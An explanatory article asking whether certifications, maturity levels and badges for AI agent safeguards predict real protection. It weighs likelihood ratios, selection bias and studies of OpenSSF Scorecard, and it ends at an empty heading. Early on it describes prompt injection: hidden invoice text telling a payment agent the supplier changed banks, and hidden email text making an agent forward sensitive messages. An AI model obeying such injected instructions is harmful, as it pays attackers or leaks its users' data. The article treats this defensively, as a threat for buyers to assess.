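# Do maturity ratings and certifications of AI safety tools track actual protection?

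## What do trust marks for AI safety tools attest?

A trust mark is any rating, level, certificate, seal or badge that buyers read as a sign of safety. Software companies have long shown such marks to customers, and the same kinds of marks now appear on safeguards for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on outside systems. A safeguard is a tool or control, such as a filter or a monitor, meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent. Buyers who cannot test a safeguard often rely on its mark. How wise that is depends on what the issuer examined and how much harm the safeguard prevents once installed.

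Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' emails, match each invoice to an order and send the payment. The agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, against its user's wishes. An attacker could send an invoice with white text on a white page telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar attack in which hidden text makes an email agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model only predicts the next piece of text and does not separate instructions from data, so developers may never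 remove the risk completely.

The company can place six safeguards around the agent:

- An input filter reads each email before the model does and holds back those that look like attacks. Such a filter is a guardrail, the name for a safeguard that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks or flags some of them.
- Tool permissions limit what the agent can do, for instance by allowing payments only to bank accounts already on file.
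- A sandbox, which is a closed-off computing environment, keeps code that the agent runs away from the company's other machines.
- A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, so that every call passes one point where the company can apply rules.
- A member of staff approves large payments. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises explicit approval before an agent makes any financial change.
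- Logging keeps a record of what the agent read and did.

The filter's guesses will sometimes be wrong, but the rule about bank accounts applies even if the model has been misled. The value of each safeguard also depends on the others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little harm to a tightly confined agent could cause a data theft if the agent has broad access to files and passwords.

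### The four families of marks

Most marks rest on an attestation, a formal statement by the provider or an auditor that stated controls exist or work. It matters who makes the statement. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, calls the provider of the thing being assessed the first party and a buyer or user the second. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user. A consultant who works under the provider's control still counts as first party. Merkel (2021) notes in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, that third parties do have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

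Each attestation also has a scope: the system, version, period and controls that it covers.

A maturity level is a step on a scale of how developed a project, product or organisation's practices are. The best-known scale in software, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), rates an organisation's processes on evidence collected by an assessment team, and the organisation normally pays for the assessment. For agents, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes" that applies to one released version. The developer, an adopter or an outsider may do the rating. The level lapses with the next release, and a result older than twelve months needs a fresh assessment before reuse. Two related scales measure something narrower. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool, scores a code repository from 0 to 10 on security practices. The Common Criteria, an international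 scheme for security products, assign an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7 for how rigorously a licensed laboratory examined a product.

Foundation graduation is the highest stage a project can reach in a software foundation, and it is granted for adoption, governance and good practice. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts much of the open-source software that runs cloud services and is funded by member companies' dues. Its technical committee interviews adopters, reviews the project and decides by a two-thirds vote. The status lasts until the committee archives the project. CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026) announced the graduation of Kyverno, a policy engine that a company could use to enforce rules on the machines where its agent runs. Kyverno had passed an outside security audit and a governance review.

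What the foundation means by a level is fairly modest. According to CNCF's *Project Metrics*, the three active levels match the "innovators", "early adopters" and "early majority" of a well-known diagram of how technology spreads, and signal which sorts of enterprise should adopt a project. The younger Agentic AI Foundation hosts a gateway of the kind the email agent needs, as *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure* reports. Its stages are Sandbox, Growth and Impact, and Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, gives the criteria: adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. Entry to the Sandbox stage brings no security scanning. (The stage has nothing to do with the sandbox that confines an agent.)

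Auditors issue compliance certificates. SOC 2 is strictly a report, written by an accountant whom the vendor hires, on a service company's security controls. The accountant follows rules of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on both. A type 1 report covers a single date, and a type 2 report covers a period. The full report goes only to readers who know the system well enough to use it, so visitors who see the logo on a vendor's website learn little about what the report covers.

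The other certificate a buyer of AI tools is likely to see is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Outside certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. One of them, Ireland's national standards authority (NSAI), quotes the applicant a price, audits in two stages, usually returns every year and recertifies every three years. It bases the length of the audit on the number of staff who work on AI, then adjusts for complexity and risk.

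Vendor and marketplace badges come from the platform that sells or lists a tool, and they vary the most. Microsoft offers two to makers of apps for its office software. For Publisher Attestation, the developer completes a self-assessment, usually in an hour or less. For Microsoft 365 Certification, the app goes through an independent audit, with penetration testing (a hired attempt to break in) every year. Both badges need yearly renewal. Microsoft (2022) described certification as free to the developer, but Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification*, from an assessor that Microsoft appointed, offers it as a paid engagement of six and a half days.

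Anthropic's *Connector verification* explains the labels on connectors, the add-ons that link its Claude models to outside services such as a mailbox. A checkmark means Anthropic has reviewed the connector for quality and security, and "Community" means it passed only automated checks. Anthropic gives no expiry date for either label and warns that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time. Docker, by contrast, approves one exact version of the code for each tool in its own catalogue of agent tools, and reviews every update again.

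### Protection as a quantity

Protection is the share of harm a safeguard prevents in a given deployment, compared with the same deployment without it:

protection = 1 − (expected loss with the safeguard ÷ expected loss without it)

Expected loss is the cost of each thing that might go wrong in a year multiplied by its probability, summed over all of them. A value of 1 means the safeguard prevents all of this loss, and 0 means it prevents none.

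An example with invented numbers shows how protection can differ from the detection rate on a product sheet. Suppose the email agent receives 40 hostile emails a year. Of these, 36 are copies of known attacks, and each has a 2.5% chance of producing a false payment. The other four are tailored by someone who has studied the company, and each has a 40% chance. Without a filter, the company should expect 36 × 0.025 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 false payments a year. At $20,000 each, the expected loss is $50,000. A filter that catches all the copies and none of the tailored emails has a detection rate of 90%, but the company should still expect 1.6 false payments and a loss of $32,000. Protection is therefore 1 − 32,000/50,000 = 0.36.

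The same filter gives protection of 1 at a second company that receives only copies, and 0 at a third that receives only tailored attacks. Its version and certificates are identical at all three companies.

Protection can be negative. Suppose the staff who approve payments become less careful because emails now arrive with a "screened" label, and tailored attacks succeed 70% of the time instead of 40%. Expected loss rises to $56,000, and protection is −0.12. This mechanism is plausible enough, since the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may passively click through approval requests, leaving only the appearance of oversight.

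The formula leaves out the safeguard's cost, the delays it causes and the invoices it wrongly blocks. Because it gives a ratio, it also doesn't show how much money is at stake. If the company already pays only accounts on file, its expected loss without the filter might be $1,000 a year. A filter with protection of 0.36 would then save $360 a year, compared with $18,000 in the first case.

### Four things a mark can describe

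An issuer can examine the organisation that makes a safeguard, the process used to develop it, the resulting product, or the product as configured in one deployment. Only the product as deployed has a level of protection in the sense just defined. The other three may be evidence of that level, but each can be sound even when the next one in the list is not.

The vendor of the input filter could do well in an audit of its management even though its development process is weak. Every AI risk could have an owner, and every release could get the prior risk assessment that the vendor's policy requires, without anyone on the filter team having written a test that sends the filter a real attack.

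Even if the team has two people review every change and runs a set of attacks against each new version, the filter can still be a poor product if it works by recognising phrases that attackers have used before. David C advises caution about this method because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs a badge for good development practice, acknowledges on its badge page for the *mcp-registry* project that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects or vulnerabilities.

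A better filter also catches the reworded attacks. The product is sound, but the company that buys it deploys it badly, connecting it only to the text of incoming emails and sending PDF attachments, which contain the invoices, straight to the model.

A tool that is weak early in the chain may still protect well. For example, one volunteer with no certificates might maintain a small tool that refuses payments to unknown accounts. If the company has switched it on and the agent cannot bypass it, it may protect better than anything else in the list.

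| Mark | Object examined | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CMMI level | Organisation's processes | Material collected by an assessment team |
| AgentStripes level | One released version of an agent | Documents and code for levels 1 and 2; observed runs from level 3 |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | Code repository, mainly as a trace of the development process | Automated checks |
| OpenSSF Best Practices badge | Development process | Maintainers' own answers |
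| Common Criteria EAL | Product | Examination by a licensed laboratory |
| CNCF graduation | Project: its software, maintainers and adoption | Adopter interviews, reviews, committee vote |
| SOC 2 report, type 2 | Controls over the system behind a service | Managers' assertion; auditor's tests over a period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Organisation's management of AI | Document review and audit |
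| Microsoft Publisher Attestation | App and its developer's practices | Developer's own answers |
| Microsoft 365 Certification | App and the way it handles data | Independent audit and penetration test |
| Anthropic "Verified" checkmark | Connector | Anthropic's own review |

No entry in the middle column covers the filter as the company using it has set it up. A SOC 2 auditor does examine a running system, but it is the vendor's. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for agent vendors, adds technical tests of the agent itself. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, still advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the vendor decides what to submit. Naik and colleagues rule out using a level on their own scale to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents.

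An examination can also cover the right object but the wrong property. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, gives the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and so needs a standard that covers the heating element as well as the cord. Similarly, a SOC 2 report may establish that the vendor of the email agent's filter guards its customers' data with care, but it does not measure the share of hostile invoices that the filter stops.

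The email agent itself might need a mark that has the same gap. *Restricted scope verification* requires apps that access the most sensitive kinds of Google user data through a server to pass a yearly assessment by an independent assessor that Google approves. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, an app that passes receives a "letter of validation" that it can handle data securely and delete it on request. An agent could meet both conditions and still pay a forged invoice. Google also lets developers skip some checks if they hold certain other certifications, so a buyer who treats the letter and the earlier certificate as separate assurances may be partly counting the same examination twice.

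## How can one tell whether a mark predicts protection?

A mark can help a buyer even if its issuer never examined protection. For instance, vendors with a clean SOC 2 report might tend to build better filters. To find out, one has to compare how common the mark is among safeguards that protect well and among those that don't.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as one number:

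likelihood ratio = P(mark | effective) ÷ P(mark | ineffective)

The bar means "given that", so the first term is the share of effective safeguards that carry the mark. Doctors use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, calculate it for smoking history as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, compared with 1.4% of patients without it, which gives a ratio of about 20. A history of 20 to 40 such years was about equally common in both groups, so its ratio is 1.01 and a doctor learns almost nothing from it.

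Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new estimate for the buyer:

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a safeguard is effective divided by the probability that it isn't.

As an invented example, suppose a market has 200 guardrails and 60 of them are effective, meaning their protection would be at least 0.5 in the buyer's deployment. Suppose also that 80% of the effective guardrails and 50% of the rest have a badge.

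| | Badge | No badge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Ineffective | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

A guardrail picked at random has a 30% chance of being effective. Among guardrails with the badge, the chance is 48/118, or 41%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds (60/140 = 0.43) by the likelihood ratio (0.8/0.5 = 1.6) gives odds of 0.69, which is a probability of 41%.

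If only 10% of the ineffective guardrails held the badge, they would make up 14 of the 62 holders, and the chance that a holder is effective would be 48/62, or 77%. The likelihood ratio would be 8. Effective guardrails would hold the badge as often as before, so the whole gain would come from fewer ineffective ones getting it. By the rough scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a minimal increase in likelihood and one between 5 and 10 is a moderate increase.

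A missing badge is also evidence. In the first case, only 12 of the 82 guardrails without a badge (15%) are effective. If all 200 guardrails had the badge, the ratio would be 1, and a badged guardrail would have the original 30% chance of being effective.

On a scale with several steps, each step has its own ratio. Deeks and Altman warn that reducing such results to "positive" and "negative" can throw away useful information. A buyer who knows only that a project is at "level 3 or above" could lose information in the same way.

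The ratio may not carry over from one market to another. A badge that keeps out worthless products but lets through mediocre ones will have a higher ratio in markets where worthless products are more common. The ratio can also differ between buyers in the same market, since protection depends on the deployment.

### What to count as success

Calculating the ratio requires sorting safeguards into effective and ineffective without looking at the mark. This is hard because nobody can observe the same company in the same year both with and without a filter, so researchers rely on substitutes for that comparison.

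**Reported vulnerabilities** are easy to count because public databases list them, but the databases omit flaws that nobody has found. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) examined 381,993 packages of ordinary software written in PHP. Only 777 had ever had a reported vulnerability, but Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt that the other 99.8% are free of security problems. A guardrail that misses every reworded attack may also have no entry in any database, because its code works as its developers intended.

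**Time to fix** measures how quickly maintainers deal with known flaws. It can be calculated only after somebody finds a flaw and somebody else repairs it. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) had usable figures for only 15% of 146,951 packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The rest either relied on components with no reported vulnerabilities or had left the vulnerable ones unpatched, so the data leave out some of the worst maintainers.

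**Breaches** are closer to actual harm, but a company can report only the breaches it notices. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) points out that organisations with better logging record more incidents for the same true exposure. Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a government survey that asked Israeli firms whether they had had to handle an attack, successful or not, in the past year. Of the 993 firms in the analysis, 46% said yes, but only about a tenth of those reported any harm.

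**Insurance claims** involve a real loss, and the victim has a reason to report it. However, insurers resolve some incidents without a formal claim, and uninsured firms do not appear in the data. Claims are also rare. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 field studies of company security, gives one insurer's overall claims frequency as 0.12%. At that rate, 10,000 policyholders would produce about 12 claims, far too few to compare several certificates.

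**Attacks stopped in tests** is the only one of these measures that a researcher can produce on demand, with the safeguard on and then off. But the researcher chooses the attacks, and may choose too few for a reliable estimate. The same review discusses a test of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies firms for basic security. The testers invented four firms and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random, 137 of which could have affected those firms. The scheme's controls wholly or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. The review expects a much lower figure in practice, because the test assumed that firms install updates promptly and because real attackers do not pick vulnerabilities at random. The email filter's 90% detection rate was misleading in the same way.

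Results can also depend on the unit that researchers study. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link to fewer claims. The review suggests that firms may have rolled it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Neither finding is about AI safeguards, but a guardrail tested on single messages could easily have the same problem.

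### Detection bias and selection

Popular products attract more scrutiny, so researchers find a larger share of their flaws. Suppose a widely used guardrail has 10 flaws and an obscure rival has 40. Researchers study the first closely and find 60% of its flaws, but few examine the second, and they find only 5%. The public record then lists six flaws for the better product and two for the worse one. If only the popular product has a badge, the badge will appear to predict worse security.

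Ruohonen and Ramadan found that popular PHP packages were more likely to have had reported vulnerabilities, although an earlier study of Java packages had concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator either way. The PHP result could reflect detection bias or attackers putting more work into popular targets, and counts of reported flaws can't separate the two. The same uncertainty applies to an early study of OpenSSF Scorecard, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), in which reported vulnerabilities rose with the score.

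One remedy is to search every product equally hard, for instance by giving each the same audit. Ruohonen and Ramadan regard audits and automated scans as closer to "real" security than reported counts. But they note that funders and researchers often use popularity to choose which projects to audit or scan, which reintroduces the bias.

Selection effects arise because firms choose whether to seek a mark. Careful firms may be more willing to go through an audit, so certified firms would have fewer breaches even if the audit changed nothing. But firms also buy security after an attack, which makes security measures look less effective than they are. In the Israeli survey, firms with more precautions were more likely to report an incident.

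Gandal and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, which affects the number of precautions a firm takes but affects incidents only through those precautions. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive, which came well before the incidents in the survey. The estimated relationship then reversed, with more precautions leading to fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, which were large and used e-commerce and cloud services, adopting six basic precautions lowered the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. This result depends on the directive affecting incidents only through the precautions measured. That seems doubtful, because Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant firm probably does other things well that the survey didn't cover.

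Their summary figures also allow a rough likelihood ratio for the firms' own statements about the directive, which resemble a self-attestation. An incident occurred at 42% of the 384 firms that reported full implementation and at 49% of the 609 that did not. So about 42% of the firms without an incident had reported full implementation, against 35% of those with one, which gives a ratio of about 1.2. A buyer who saw a firm report full implementation could raise their estimate of the chance that it had been free of incidents from 54% to 58%. These figures cover company security in general and count failed attacks as incidents, so they shouldn't be read as an estimate for any mark on AI tools.

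### Comparing like with like

Differences in vendor size often distort comparisons between certified and uncertified vendors. Suppose 80 of 100 large vendors are certified, but only 20 of 100 small ones are. Large vendors attract more attackers, so each has a 20% chance of a breach, compared with 5% for each small vendor. Certification doesn't change either figure. We would still expect 17 breaches among the 100 certified vendors and 8 among the 100 uncertified ones, which makes certification look harmful even though it has no effect.

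In one study of web-hosting companies covered by the 2024 review, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme describe how simple statistics can link more security spending, or even installing updates, with more compromise. Security does matter once researchers account for threat and exposure.

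Researchers usually account for other differences between vendors by using regression with controls. They fit an equation in which breaches depend on the certificate and on other recorded traits, such as size and industry. The coefficient on the certificate estimates the difference between certified and uncertified vendors whose other traits are the same. For the invented vendors, it would be zero. This method is harder to use when outcomes are rare. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* cites a rule of thumb of ten events for every variable in the equation. A study with a certificate and four controls would therefore need 50 events, or about 42,000 policyholders at a claims frequency of 0.12%.

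In propensity score matching, the researcher first estimates each vendor's probability of being certified, given its recorded traits, and then pairs certified with uncertified vendors whose probabilities are close. Here the probability is 80% for a large vendor and 20% for a small one, so the researcher pairs vendors of the same size, and the false effect disappears. But there are only 20 uncertified large vendors for 80 certified ones. Austin (2011) explains in *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding* that the researcher can use the same uncertified vendor in several pairs or leave some certified vendors out.

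Both methods rest on what Austin calls the "no unmeasured confounders" assumption. If nobody recorded how skilled each vendor's engineers were, neither method can correct for differences in skill. The two methods can also disagree. Zahan and Williams found that a higher Scorecard score went with faster fixes in a regression but slower fixes after matching.

Random assignment balances the unrecorded traits as well, on average. An issuer with 200 willing applicants could draw lots for 100 places and compare the two groups' breaches in later years. None of the 18 studies in the 2024 review was a randomised trial. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), a study of whether funding makes open-source software safer, considered a randomised trial but judged it impractical because it would have been expensive and many projects have no clear person to pay. The study instead compared funded and unfunded projects,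 and acknowledges that good security practices may attract funding as easily as funding improves them.

A company could also test the safeguard itself by sending a randomly chosen half of its incoming emails through the filter. That would estimate protection directly, with no need for a mark. But the expected number of false payments by the email agent is only 1.25 a year in the unfiltered half and 0.8 in the filtered half, so the company would wait many years for a clear answer.

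### Prediction and causation

Certified firms may do better than others without certification being the reason. The 2024 review gives an example from ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases and firms without it in 81%. A second login step has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files. More likely, firms that use it are better run and also recover better. Similarly, *Risky Business* (2019) reports that security weaknesses visible from outside explain nearly half the variation in how often organisations' machines join botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, but that one of these weaknesses, an outdated encryption setting, may not itself cause more attacks.

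A buyer choosing between two filters may need only the first claim. If good vendors tend to hold a certificate, the buyer can use it to find them, even if the audit taught those vendors nothing. The lottery for certification would be the wrong experiment for this buyer, because drawing lots removes the tendency of better vendors to seek the mark. A government that wants to make a certificate compulsory needs the second claim, as does a vendor that hopes an audit will improve its product.

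The buyer still has to ask what the mark adds to information they can easily get, such as a vendor's size. Among the 200 invented vendors, a buyer who knows a vendor's size learns nothing more about its protection from its certificate.

A purely predictive mark can also stop predicting protection once buyers rely on it. Suppose 10% of ineffective guardrails hold the badge, so that a holder has a 77% chance of being effective. Large customers then insist on the badge, and weak vendors hire consultants to help them pass the audit without changing their products. Once 80% of ineffective guardrails hold the badge, the chance that a holder is effective falls back to 30%.

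## Do open-source scores and foundation graduation go with safer software?

Security practices that sound sensible can still fail. Zahan (2025), in *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*, gives the example of rules requiring capitals, numbers and symbols in passwords. Experts long assumed these rules helped, until studies found that people responded by reusing old passwords with small, predictable changes.

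Open-source projects are a good place to look for similar disappointments, because anyone can see how a project works and which flaws people have reported in it. Most of the research uses OpenSSF Scorecard, which scores code repositories from 0 to 10, and covers ordinary JavaScript, Python and Go packages. None of it covers AI safeguards. But Scorecard can also score an open-source guardrail, and a buyer comparing one that scores 7 with one that scores 4 will want to know whether the higher score means safer software.

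### From checks to a score

Scorecard runs 18 checks and scores each from 0 to 10. Code-Review, for example, estimates the share of recent changes that a second person approved. Security-Policy searches for a file with instructions for outsiders on how to report a flaw. OpenSSF gives each check a risk level, which sets the check's weight in the final average: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. An inconclusive check returns −1 and doesn't count toward the average.

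Here are two invented repositories, with only six checks to keep the sum short:

| Check | Weight | Repository A | Repository B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Security-Policy | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| License | 2.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | no result | no result |

For repository A, the calculation is

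(10 × 10 + 7.5 × 4 + 7.5 × 8 + 5 × 10 + 2.5 × 10) ÷ 32.5 = 265 ÷ 32.5 = 8.2

Repositories A and B both score 8.2. The Vulnerabilities check starts at 10 and loses a point for each known, unfixed flaw. A has two such flaws and scores 8 on this check, while B has eight and scores 2. B reaches the same total because it reviews every change. OpenSSF warns that a project can reach the same total in several ways, and that the total doesn't show which practices the project follows.

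The individual checks are rough too. CI-Tests searches recent changes for the names of well-known testing services to judge whether a project tests changes before accepting them. OpenSSF notes that a project using other tools may get a low score. According to Zahan, the check for static analysis (software that scans code for errors) recognises only three tools, and a project with one maintainer cannot pass Code-Review however carefully that person works. A small payment-blocking tool maintained by one volunteer would lose points on both of these checks.

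Scorecard's checks also change over time. When *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) surveyed practices in npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, a repository with no automated workflows could get full marks for workflow safety. Zahan and Williams found that Scorecard now returns −1 in such cases. A project's score can therefore change between two years without any change in the project.

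### More practices, more reported flaws

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, the 2022 study that found more reported vulnerabilities at higher scores, started with scores for about 959,000 npm and PyPI packages and kept the 2,422 that had at least one vulnerability in either of two public databases. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, so a package with a 7 would have about two more than a package with a 3. But the score explained only 4% of the variation between packages, and models that used the individual checks explained at most 12%.

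This is weak evidence against the score. The average package in the sample had 72 million downloads a year, so detection bias could account for much of the result. The sample also left out packages with no recorded vulnerabilities, including any projects that good practices had kept free of them. Zahan and Williams add that the study compared each package's current score with all the vulnerabilities in its history. A project that improved its practices after a series of serious flaws would have both a high score and many recorded vulnerabilities.

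In 2022 Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, trained a model to sort 12,786 Java projects into those with and without known vulnerabilities. It found that the most useful Scorecard checks for this were Code-Review, Binary-Artifacts, Pinned-Dependencies and Branch-Protection. A check can be useful for sorting whether high scores go with more vulnerabilities or fewer, so a buyer can't tell from this ranking whether a high score is a good sign. Veracode, another security vendor, has also used Scorecard in its reporting on open-source software. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject.

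### A larger study with controls

Zahan later repeated the test on 145,817 npm packages, including packages with no reported flaws. This time Zahan counted the vulnerabilities still open when the tool calculated the score, both in the package and in all its dependencies (the other packages it needs to run). Zahan also measured two delays. Time to remediate is how long a package keeps using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version comes out, and time to update is the same delay for any outdated dependency.

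Zahan fitted a regression that controlled for each repository's age, size, downloads, contributors, number of dependencies and time since the last change. Zahan then matched packages in the top quarter of scores with similar packages from the rest.

| Outcome | Change per extra point, all packages | Top quarter compared with matched packages (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Open known vulnerabilities | 18% fewer | 5.2 fewer (4.7 to 5.7) |
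| Time to remediate | 5% shorter | 217 days shorter (193 to 242) |
| Time to update | 3% longer | 52 days shorter (45 to 60) |

These differences are large, but they are averages over very uneven data. In the almost identical dataset Zahan and Williams used for an earlier version of the study, packages had an average of 16.4 open vulnerabilities, but the median was one and the maximum was 637. A package with one open vulnerability can't have 5.2 fewer, so most of the difference must come from packages with many.

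The top quarter also starts at a score of 3. The mean in npm is 2.4, and 93% of the repositories have no security policy. So the matched comparison is mostly between projects that follow a few of the practices and projects that follow hardly any. It is little help to a buyer choosing between a 7 and a 4, since both are in the top group.

The result for time to remediate is the least settled, and it again rests on only 15% of the packages. In the earlier version, matching showed that fixes took about 75 days longer in high-scoring packages, but in the revised version they are 217 days faster. The revised version moved the dividing line from the median score to the top quarter, added the time since the last change to the controls, and changed how the difference is calculated. Any of these changes could have reversed the result. The narrow interval of 193 to 242 days offers little reassurance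 because it reflects only sampling error.

### Upkeep and circularity

All three of Zahan's outcomes largely measure upkeep. A package gains an open vulnerability when someone reports a flaw in a dependency and the maintainers don't move to a fixed version. A team that updates promptly will do well on all three outcomes even if it writes careless code. The outcomes are still useful to a buyer, because attackers exploit old flaws in dependencies, but they don't measure the share of hostile emails that a guardrail stops.

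The vulnerability result is also partly circular, because Vulnerabilities is one of the checks in the score and Zahan used that check to count the open vulnerabilities. Zahan therefore dropped the check from the analysis of individual practices, but describes no such correction to the overall score.

Six of the 18 checks give no result for most npm repositories, and the weights of the other twelve add up to 67.5. Raising the Vulnerabilities check from 0 to 10 therefore adds roughly 1.1 points to the total score (7.5 × 10 ÷ 67.5). A repository that scores 2.0 with ten or more open vulnerabilities would score about 3.1 with none, which is enough to put it in the top quarter. Some of the 5.2 fewer vulnerabilities may simply reflect the fact that the total score includes this check. Repeating the analysis with the check removed from the total would show how much.

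The two measures of speed are less exposed to this problem, because neither is a direct input to the score.

Results for packages written in Go are less encouraging. *Aggregating Security Measures from the Dependency Tree* (Elder, Klevans and colleagues, 2025) tested six checks on 27,951 packages, again counting open vulnerabilities in each package and its dependencies. Higher scores on Code-Review, Fuzzing, Maintained and Security-Policy went with more vulnerabilities. Only Branch-Protection, which covers who can change the main copy of the code and how, went with fewer. The effects were tiny. For example, a Fuzzing score ten points higher went with 0.13 more vulnerabilities. The regression did not control for age, size or popularity, so it is weaker evidence than Zahan's matched comparison.

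Most checks cover only the project's own repository, which is a further problem for a safeguard built on many other packages. Elder and colleagues replaced each score with one that accounted for the dependencies, often by using the lowest score among them. Code-Review scores fell for 4,775 packages. But the new scores were hardly better indicators of vulnerabilities, and the link between high Code-Review scores and more vulnerabilities became stronger.

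### Which practices matter

Zahan also ranked the individual checks by how much they helped predict the three outcomes. Contributors, which awards points for having developers from several organisations, came first each time. Code-Review and License came second and third, in varying order. After matching, packages with high scores for Contributors, License and Pinned-Dependencies (specifying the exact version of each dependency) did better on all three outcomes.

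The licence result is an example of prediction without causation. A licence sets the legal terms for using the code, and Zahan points out that the check has no inherent link to security. Perhaps maintainers who remember to add a licence are also more careful in other ways. Any project could add the file in a minute, so the check would probably stop predicting security if buyers began to rely on it.

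Code-Review was associated with worse results on all three outcomes. Zahan suggests that projects with reviewers find more of their flaws, and Elder and colleagues explain their Go results similarly. That can't be the whole explanation, because other people find most of the flaws in a project's dependencies, and better detection doesn't explain why reviewed projects update more slowly. A simpler possibility is that every update has to wait for a reviewer. Zahan and Williams suggested this kind of overhead in the earlier version of the study.

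The Branch-Protection check was associated with more vulnerabilities in npm and fewer in Go, so a buyer has no good reason to favour a project based on that check alone.

The benefits also varied by project type. Among repositories with recent activity, those with top-quarter scores had 48% fewer open vulnerabilities than their matched counterparts. Among the smallest repositories, updates took 146 days longer in those with top-quarter scores. The favourable results are strongest for established projects with many contributors, which is a reason for particular caution when using the score to judge a small, new guardrail.

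### What graduation adds

Neither Zahan nor Elder and colleagues recorded whether a project belonged to a software foundation, so their results are relevant to graduation only where its criteria resemble Scorecard's checks. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) graduates projects based on adoption, governance, good practice and an outside security audit.

Adopters' reports to CNCF's technical committee are good evidence that the software runs reliably, but users notice some failures of a safeguard much sooner than others. If a policy engine blocks a genuine payment, somebody will complain the same day, but the company may not find out for months that it let a forged one through. So adopters can sincerely recommend an engine that blocks too little.

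A governance review looks at how a project makes decisions and who controls it. The nearest Scorecard check is Contributors, because a project with developers from several organisations depends less on any one of them. That check came first in Zahan's ranking, which gives some indirect support for the governance criterion, at least as a sign of upkeep.

CNCF requires the OpenSSF Best Practices badge, which has passing, silver and gold levels. Projects certify themselves, according to the standard text on badge pages such as OpenSSF's *package-manager-hardening*. The same text recommends review by several people before a release because it can help find vulnerabilities that are otherwise hard to spot. The npm data can't be used to judge the badge's value, because only about one repository in a thousand had made any progress towards it and Zahan therefore left it out of the analysis. Scorecard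 gives the badge a weight of 2.5, the same as a licence file.

An outside audit is the criterion closest to a test of the software. Specialists from outside the project search the code for flaws, and for a policy engine they might establish that an attacker can't crash or bypass it. But they examine only the code as it stood at the time, not the rules that customers write later.

Scorecard is better than graduated status for checking whether software is still maintained, because graduated status has no expiry date. OpenSSF rescans a million of the most widely used projects every week, and the Maintained check covers only the past 90 days. If a project's maintainers left, its score would drop within a few months, perhaps long before the committee archived the project.

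The Agentic AI Foundation's stage criteria are much more like CNCF's first two criteria than like CNCF's audit. Buyers familiar with CNCF graduation shouldn't assume that a high stage at the younger foundation involves the same examination.

### A graduated policy engine in use

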